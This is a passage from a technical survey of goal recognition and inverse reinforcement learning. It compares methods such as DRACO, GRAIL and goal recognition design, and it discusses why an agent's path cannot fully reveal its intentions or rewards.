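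Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO in two simulated environments. In MiniGrid, an agent turns and moves forward on a grid until it reaches a goal square, sometimes with lava in the way. In Panda-Gym, a robot arm reaches for one of two to four spheres. In MiniGrid, they compared DRACO with GRAQL and with Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method. DRACO received pictures of the grid, GRAQL received coordinates, and the planner had a full written description.

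The researchers removed steps at random from each path, leaving the recognisers with between 10 and 100 per cent of it. Ten per cent of a nine-step path is about one step, which might be right beside the goal, so these results aren't comparable with the commuter program's accuracy after the first quarter of a trip. All three recognisers were perfect with at least half the steps. The table gives some of their F-scores with fewer steps. An F-score combines how often a recogniser's answers are right with how often it finds the true goal, and a perfect score is 1.

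| Problem | Steps observed | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, open grid | 10% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Three goals, lava | 10% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Three goals, open grid | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Three goals, lava | 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Nageris and colleagues conclude that DRACO does best when observations are scarce. That holds on the open grid, but the planner did better with lava. Each row covers only ten problems. In the second row, DRACO identified the right goal in six of them. The paper reports its accuracy for that row as 0.73 because the measure also counts wrong goals that DRACO correctly rejected.

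The first row is more puzzling. In that problem, an efficient agent can take up to six of its nine steps before its route reveals the goal, and Nageris and colleagues say the observed movements can be impossible to tell apart. The planner may have been right to give both goals the same probability, yet DRACO identified the true goal all ten times and scored it far above the other.

The test agents may explain this. Nageris and colleagues trained them with a different algorithm from DRACO's, but both are actor-critic methods. An agent that learns by practice can settle on one of several equally short routes. If DRACO's policies and the test agents settled on the same route, DRACO could benefit from a habit that a planner would not predict and that a person might not share. The difference in inputs could also have contributed.

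GRAQL could handle the robot arm only after the researchers divided the arm's space into steps of 0.03 centimetres. DRACO's F-scores were similar or better, and replacing a tenth or a fifth of the arm's actions with poor ones barely affected them. DRACO trained in about 14 minutes on average and GRAQL in more than 18 hours, although DRACO used a graphics processor and GRAQL mostly didn't. DRACO's networks took up 8 megabytes and GRAQL's tables about 3,200. After training, each took about a tenth of a second per problem, while the planner, which needed no training, took about two seconds.

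### GRAIL: learning from recorded paths

DRACO's policy for a goal doesn't have to be optimal, as long as it resembles the agent's behaviour towards that goal more than its behaviour towards any other. Habits can break this condition. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person whose grocery shop is northeast of home and whose workplace is southeast. Walking east and then north to the shop takes as long as walking north and then east, but the person nearly always goes north first because they like the park there. If they set off east, they are probably going to work. A recogniser based only on route efficiency can't infer this, because an efficient route to either place can begin with a step east.

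GRAIL therefore learns each goal's policy from recordings of agents pursuing that goal. Elhadad and colleagues tried three training methods. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the recorded action from each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains one network to distinguish the recordings from the policy's behaviour, and trains the policy until the two are hard to tell apart. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also learns a reward that could explain the recordings. GRAIL uses only the policy that comes with this reward, so recognition doesn't depend on whether the reward is what the agent actually wants. All three methods use the squared-error score from the corridor example.

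The researchers recreated the park example on a nine-by-nine grid. The simulated agent always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. Given 20 to 40 per cent of a path, all three versions of GRAIL had perfect F-scores, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. GRAQL's training runs had mostly gone east first for both goals, which shows that training can itself produce a preference for one route. The test was easy for GRAIL because the agent's two routes differ from the first step.

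In another test, the agent made pointless turns before each action. The table compares this clumsy agent with an efficient one.

| Agent | Goals | Path observed | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Clumsy | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Clumsy | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
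| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Cloning helps most when the agent is clumsy and there are many goals. It is the best method in the third row but the worst in both rows for the efficient agent.

Elhadad and colleagues compared GRAIL with a baseline, DRACO, on a robot arm with four possible targets, giving the recognisers only 2 per cent of each path. When the arm's movements were noisy, GRAIL's F-score was up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's. The paper is inconsistent about noise-free movement. According to its introduction, GRAIL matches or slightly trails recognisers trained by reinforcement learning, but in its results section every version of GRAIL outperforms DRACO.

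Training on the grid took about 5 seconds per goal for cloning, 60 for GAIL, 240 for AIRL and 300 for GRAQL. Cloning needs no simulator, but someone must first collect recordings. The researchers used seven per goal on the grid and 150 per goal for the arm.

The test paths came from the same simulated agents as the training recordings, which GRAQL and DRACO had no access to. The comparison therefore shows how much it helps to know an agent's habits, as thirty days of GPS readings helped the commuter program, but not how GRAIL would handle an agent it wasn't trained on. If somebody prefers to walk east to the shop, a recogniser trained on the park lover would wrongly predict that they were going to work.

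Even a policy cloned from the right person's walks can lack data for some places. Once the park lover steps east, they are in a place that no recorded walk to the shop passes through. The shop policy still predicts an action there, but the recordings don't determine what that action should be.

### New goals, path shapes and hidden teams

DRACO and GRAIL both need a new policy whenever someone adds a goal. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines online dynamic goal recognition, a version of the problem in which goals can appear at any time. In the paper's example, an observer first asks which Massachusetts town a conference visitor is heading for, then which attraction in Amherst, and then which exhibit in a museum.

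Their method trains policies for a few base goals and blends them into a policy for each new one. At every cell, the method gives more weight to base goals that lie in nearly the same direction as the new goal. If the new goal is due east, a base goal to the northeast has a similarity of 0.71 and one due north has a similarity of 0. Preparing for a new goal took 1.56 seconds, compared with 485 seconds for GRAQL. On an empty grid, the average F-score was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for GRAQL. The researchers expect blending to fail where the value of an action changes abruptly from one place to the next.

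A neural network can also take the goal as an input, so that one policy covers every goal. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) compares this version of DRACO with the original. For a robot arm, the single policy was nearly as accurate as separate policies after the first 30 per cent of the path (0.86 compared with 0.90). In a maze of four rooms, the accuracy of separate policies rose from 0.56 after 30 per cent of the path to 0.87 after all of it, while the single policy's accuracy stayed at 0.22.

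This comparison may make the separate policies look better than they are. The benchmark uses the same collection of trained agents to generate the observed paths and to support the recognisers, so DRACO may sometimes compare an agent's path with that agent's own policy.

In *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) sample several near-optimal routes to each goal in advance instead of using a learned policy. They then find the route whose shape is closest to the observed path. A path signature describes a shape with a fixed-length list of numbers. The simplest entries are the total changes in each coordinate, and later ones also depend on the order of the changes. For a walk one block east and one block north, with x measured eastward and y northward, one entry is ∫ x dy. It equals 1 if the person goes east first, because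 x is already 1 while y changes, and 0 if they go north first. The signature can thus distinguish the two routes to the grocery shop even after they meet again.

On maps from the game StarCraft, the new method was right 50.7 per cent of the time and took 0.03 seconds. The best earlier method was right 47.9 per cent of the time. Adding dynamic time warping, which aligns paths travelled at different speeds, raised the new method's accuracy to 53.6 per cent but took 20.5 seconds. These gains are smaller than the standard deviations, which are about nine points.

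Sometimes the observer doesn't know which agents are working together. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy that takes a candidate team and a candidate goal as inputs. They sum the log probabilities the policy assigns to the observed actions, so evidence accumulates as it does under Bayes' rule.

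In their test, four agents in two hidden pairs stacked blocks, with more than seven million possible combinations of teams and goals. The recogniser's final answer was right in every replay, and ruling out combinations that couldn't rank first made it 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as checking every combination. It identified the teams after an average of 1.6 steps, which was probably easy because each team had its own set of blocks. Without noise, it identified the goals only after 6.4 of 7 steps. The trained policy apparently generated the five trajectories used at each noise level, which would again favour the recogniser.

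### What the missing layers would add

None of these recognisers uses a policy hierarchy. The planner-based recogniser of Zhang and colleagues has a hierarchy of tasks, but people wrote it by hand. Even in the conference visitor example, the town, the attraction and the exhibit are separate lists of goals, and no policy for reaching the town selects a policy for reaching the museum.

In the eight-room building, a recogniser such as DRACO could therefore estimate the agent's final exit but not whether the agent was heading for C. It would also have to learn shared journeys, such as the walk across the north wing to C, separately for each goal, as a flat model would in the kitchen.

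Separate policies can also favour one goal when the agent's movement doesn't distinguish between the goals. Agents bound for S and E behave identically in the north wing, so the probabilities of the two goals should stay tied until C. Two networks trained separately will give the same steps there slightly different probabilities. If one gives each of 20 observed steps a probability of 0.72 and the other gives each 0.68, a likelihood score favours the first goal by about 3 to 1 because of differences in training alone. A shared policy for reaching C would give both goals exactly the same score over those steps.

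A hierarchy might also make the policies easier to learn. According to *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025), policies for nearby goals are easier to train than policies for distant ones, partly because good examples are easier to sample. A higher-level policy can choose a series of nearby subgoals for such a policy to reach. This approach would suit the four-room maze where the single policy did badly. But the paper is about acting rather than inferring goals, and also about whether a flat policy could gain the same benefit.

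Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) directly compared layered and flat recognisers in *HiVAE*, though their layers aren't policies. Their network passes information about a path through three sets of hidden variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, before it predicts the destination. On simulated walks across a campus map with 3,185 places, it did better with three layers than with two or one. The researchers acknowledge that nothing ties these variables to the mental states they are named after.

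The network's results are also hard to interpret as inference from movement. Its error barely changed as it received more of the path. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the error was 0.104 after a quarter of the path and 0.102 after 95 per cent. Each simulated agent made 1,000 trips, all by shortest paths, so the network may have learned to recognise familiar trips from how they start.

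A later paper from the same group, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), has a better-controlled comparison. During training, the simulator supplied each agent's true preferences and its beliefs about which places were open. One network predicted the destination from the current path and its own estimates of those preferences and beliefs. Another was trained the same way but could bypass the estimates. The two networks had similar accuracy, so forcing the prediction to go through the estimates did not clearly improve it.

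The layer let the researchers change an estimated belief and see what the network would then predict. When they marked a place as closed in an agent's beliefs, the network predicted that the agent was less likely to go there. The learned behaviours in the kitchen did not allow this kind of prediction when somebody moved the coffee machine. The layer represents what an agent wants and believes but not the stages of its route, so it can't show which door the agent is heading for.

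## When one path fits several intentions

An observer can't always infer an agent's intention from its path, even with perfect tracking. Two goals can share a route, the true goal can be missing from the list of candidates, and the same path can result from a desire, a habit or a mistake. Changing the floor plan, the list or the observer's assumptions sometimes resolves these ambiguities.

### Routes that share a beginning

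Suppose two exits, A and B, are each 12 steps from an office, and the shortest routes to them share the first 8 steps. Until the ninth step, an efficient agent gives no evidence about which exit it wants, just as S and E stayed tied until door C.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a way to measure this property of a layout and to improve it. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the longest stretch an optimal agent can travel before its goal is certain:

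wcd = max { |π| : π begins an optimal path to G′ and an optimal path to G″, where G′ ≠ G″ }

Here |π| is the number of steps in π, and G′ and G″ are any two of the possible goals. For the two exits, the measure is 8. The measure relies on the assumptions that agents take optimal routes, that each action has only one possible result, and that the observer sees everything.

Adding a route doesn't always lower the measure. Suppose there is also a 12-step route to B that leaves the shared stretch after 3 steps. Agents who take it reveal their goal at the fourth step, but others bound for B may still take the old route, so the worst case is still 8. A barrier on the old route to B, just after the eighth step, lowers the measure to 3 without making any agent walk further. If the new route took 14 steps, Keren and colleagues would not allow the barrier, because they require the shortest route to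 every goal to stay the same length.

To calculate the measure, their program plans routes for two imaginary agents that start together and have different goals. Each step they take together earns a small discount, so they stay together for as long as they can. The total discount must be less than the cost of one step, or a detour could become worthwhile. For 12-step routes, the discount on each shared step can be anything less than 1/12 of a step's cost. If there are more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and keeps the largest result.

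The main example is an airport hall with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn, so the measure is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes them turn at once, which lowers the measure to 0 without lengthening any shortest route.

Most of the test problems allowed no such reduction. A program that searched for moves to forbid lowered the measure in 21 per cent of grid-navigation problems, 47 per cent of problems in a second grid domain, and 9 per cent of block-stacking problems. The average reduction in each grid domain was about 3.4 steps, apparently counting only the problems that improved.

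Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, tested a wider range of changes, such as making an agent collect a key before taking a certain route. In grid navigation, the measure averaged 10.1 steps when the observer saw every action. Making up to four changes lowered it in 82 per cent of the problems, but by only about 1.3 steps on average.

The same paper shows how much could be gained from better sensors. When sensors missed some actions and confused others, the average for grid navigation was 15.9 steps. Keren and colleagues prove that no sensor can bring this value below the one for full observation, which was 10.1 steps. Perfect sensors could therefore remove 5.8 steps, and the rest come from the routes themselves.

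A redesign can also fail if agents don't take the shortest route. If airport passengers may walk up to two steps further than necessary, the single barrier leaves the measure unchanged at 6. Three barriers are enough to reduce it to 0.

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, therefore based their redesigns on how people actually move. They recruited 200 people to play navigation games on a six-by-six grid. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71 per cent of the moves made by a test group of players, while a neural network trained on the other players' moves predicted 84 per cent. They then used each model to redesign 30 grids, making up to 20 changes to each, and recruited another 200 people to play on the original and altered versions.

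The redesigns based on the neural network worked best. People with different goals made fewer of the same moves, and a Bayesian program inferred their goals more accurately from partial paths. The program used the same neural network as its model of human behaviour, which may have favoured those redesigns, but that wouldn't affect the count of shared moves. Twenty changes is a lot for a grid of 36 cells, and far fewer might be possible in a real building.

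Worst-case distinctiveness doesn't depend on how common each goal is. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead measures how much a trajectory reduces the observer's uncertainty about the goal on average. This quantity is the mutual information between goal and trajectory:

I(goal; path) = H(goal) − H(goal | path)

H(goal) is the observer's uncertainty about the goal, measured in bits. It is 1 bit when two exits are equally probable, and the observer gains that whole bit at the ninth step because the first eight are the same for both exits. If nine in ten people use exit A, the ninth step provides only 0.47 bits on average, because the observer was already fairly sure of the goal. The same walks therefore give different amounts of information to observers with different priors.

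Designers can also use these methods to make goals harder to recognise, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes this kind of privacy among its aims. An agent aware of an observer may choose a misleading path.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Posteriors can't show that the true goal is missing from the list, as with the water cooler in the corridor. Recent definitions of goal recognition, including those in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), still assume that the list includes the true goal.

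Suppose an observer gives goals A and B equal priors, and the likelihood of the agent's path is 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B. Bayes' rule then gives A a posterior of 67 per cent and B 33 per cent. Likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same posteriors, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters.

A likelihood of 0.02 doesn't always mean a bad fit, since any particular long path is improbable. If an agent steps towards its exit with probability 0.8, even the most probable path of 20 steps has a likelihood of only 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. But if agents heading for A or B usually produce paths with likelihoods of around 0.2, both goals fit this path badly, and the posteriors don't show it.

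One option is to add "some other goal" to the list of possible goals. The observer might give it a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.2, leaving a prior of 0.45 for each of the two named goals.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.0090 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.13 |
| Some other goal | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.60 |

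A is still twice as probable as B, but the observer now thinks that the agent probably wants neither.

This conclusion depends on the prior and likelihood assumed for the catch-all. If its prior were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its posterior would be 12 per cent. If its prior stayed at 0.1 but its likelihood were 0.02, its posterior would be 13 per cent.

The observer could estimate the prior for "some other goal" from records of how often earlier visitors had unlisted goals. The likelihood is harder to estimate, because this catch-all doesn't specify where the agent would go. It can't give every path a high likelihood, because the probabilities of all possible paths of a given length must add up to 1. For example, at most five of them can have a likelihood of 0.2.

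A catch-all hypothesis for unlisted goals is useless if it is too vague. Suppose that under this hypothesis, the agent picks one of four directions at random at each step. A six-step path then has a likelihood of (1/4)⁶, or about 0.0002, and the catch-all's posterior probability falls to 0.2 per cent. The catch-all needs to describe how people generally move, as the commuter program's untrained model did by using the street map and bus stops.

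The observer can also test the fit without choosing a prior for the catch-all. It could simulate 1,000 walks to A and 1,000 to B, then count how many in each group fit that group's goal as badly as the real path does. If only five in each group do, the observer has good reason to doubt the list. But the observer can't tell from this test how likely the list is to be incomplete or what is missing from it. Elhadad and colleagues describe GRAIL's closed set of goals as a limitation, and say that handling other goals would require further tools, such as novelty detection and goal discovery.

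A bad fit can have another cause. The agent may want A and simply not move in the way the observer's model expects.

### A wish, a habit or a mistake

A visitor leaves an office building every evening by the east door, which leads to the car park. The west door leads to the street. The visitor may want the car park, or may have no preference and use the east door out of habit. Or they may want the street but have an old floor plan that shows it on the east side.

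Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this kind of ambiguity mathematically. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all the agent's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both p and the reward R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward.

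A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this standard, some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward for each action that π happens to choose, and its planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
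- The agent gets a penalty for each action that π chooses, and its planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

These descriptions are short because they contain little except π. Any pair that produces π must contain enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, since it would also have to specify each bias and its strength.

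Even if the observer ruled out these three pairs, they could not use simplicity to distinguish the true pair from its exact opposite. Reversing the reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best produces the same behaviour, and lengthens the description by little more than two minus signs.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the true pair could have the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account is more complex, which they support with evidence about human biases but don't prove. But more observation would not help identify the true pair, because they already assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy.

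A program that only predicts which door the visitor will use doesn't need to tell the explanations apart, because all of them lead to the east door. An assistant does need to, since it should direct a mistaken visitor to the west door and leave other visitors alone. Similarly, the program could identify the wrong bus as an error only once it had the commuter's stated destination. An AHMM would not distinguish the explanations either, because its policies can end in the same way whether the agent has succeeded or failed.

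### Changing the building, asking and intervening

We can separate the explanations by watching the visitor in different circumstances. Suppose somebody puts a clear sign on each door or, with no new signs, the car park moves to the west side and the visitor hears about it. The table shows which door each explanation predicts in each case. In the last row, the visitor always chooses the door that serves their own aim worst.

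| Explanation | Aim | At first | With signs | With the car park moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | Reach the car park | East | East | West |
| Habit | None | East | East | East |
| Mistake | Reach the street | East | West | East |
| Reversed wish | Avoid the car park | East | East | West |

Together, the two changes distinguish a wish, a habit and a mistake. No change could distinguish the first row from the last, because the reversed planner always cancels out the reversed reward. Almost everyone would dismiss the last row because people don't reliably defeat their own purposes, but that is an assumption about planners that the visitor's behaviour can't confirm.

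Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Inverse planning uses one of them, the expectation that agents move efficiently.

Looking inside the agent also requires such assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is stronger. Seeing that her decision used the cards and not Bob's behaviour would suggest to an observer that she wants the money. But the observer would first have to know which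 parts of her thinking represent the cards.

Asking people about their goals is often easier than inferring them from a path. The commuter's assistant did this when it displayed pictures of likely destinations, and a visitor could explain in a few words why they use the east door. Their answer is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Someone with an old floor plan would also sincerely say that the east door leads to the street, so the observer still has to check the answer against the building.

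An observer can also intervene so that different explanations predict different behaviour. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer acts to identify the goal early and with confidence. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how to change an agent's incentives so that different types of agent act differently. For example, free coffee by the west door might attract 60 per cent of people who use the east door out of habit and 10 per cent of those who use it to reach their cars. If a visitor goes for the coffee, the odds that they use the east door out of habit rather than to reach their car rise sixfold.

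### What behaviour reveals once a planner is assumed

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, assumes that the agent either acts optimally or chooses according to a formula like the softmax rule from the maze experiments. This assumption rules out most of the absurd explanations, but more than one reward can still fit the same behaviour.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result for one such planner. Even with unlimited data, behaviour determines the reward only up to changes of the form

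r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, γ is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later, and E[Φ(s′)] is the average value of Φ in the next state. Suppose one person is indifferent to the coffee machine, while another gains 5 units of reward on arriving there and loses 5 on leaving. If γ is 1 and nobody stays at the machine for good, the gain and loss cancel, so the two people take the same routes.

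Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economics and machine learning separately arrived at similar formulas. Both fields find that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer uses the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard planner models, every reward that fits the behaviour leads to equally good decisions as long as the environment stays the same. This guarantee doesn't extend to a new environment.

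Suppose a shortcut through a building works nine times out of ten, because its door sometimes jams. One agent gets a reward of 10 for getting through and nothing otherwise. Another gets 9 for trying the shortcut, whether or not it gets through. The shortcut is worth 9 on average to both, so both prefer a longer route worth 9.5. After somebody repairs the door, the shortcut is worth 10 to the first agent and still 9 to the second. The first now takes the shortcut and the second doesn't, although they behaved the same way before the repair.

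Watching the agents after the repair would reveal the difference. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues, who showed that combining behaviour from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. This works better here than against the reversed wish, because the observer now assumes the planner is known.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is fairly close to the harmless case. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Since the recommendations were for roads that people already use, the researchers didn't need to know exactly why travellers preferred them.

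### When the assumed planner is wrong

No simple formula describes human planning exactly, so Skalse and Abate also ask which errors in the planner model an observer can tolerate. The answer depends partly on which aspects of the inferred reward must be correct.

If the inferred reward only has to lead to the same optimal behaviour as the true reward, the softmax model works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the inferred reward also has to rank all policies correctly, the softmax model tolerates only an error in β, the parameter for the agent's reliability. The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors under either requirement.

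With any of the standard models, a small error about the environment or about how much the agent values the future can lead an observer to infer a very wrong reward. In the shortcut example, an observer who thinks the door never jams might conclude that the agents dislike the shortcut, when they are only allowing for the risk. These results describe what can go wrong in the worst case, not what usually happens. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong planner model caused large errors but a more accurate one reduced them.

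An observer can also avoid choosing an exact planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses behaviour from several imperfect agents and assumes only a limit on how far each falls short of the best possible result. For each agent, the method finds every reward consistent with this limit, then keeps only those that fit all the agents.

An observer might apply the method to two colleagues heading for the same exit from different offices, assuming that neither will walk more than four steps further than necessary. The first colleague's path fits exits N and E, and the second's fits E and S, so the observer concludes that they are heading for E. But if the first colleague was going to S and wandered six steps out of the way, the observer has ruled out the right exit.
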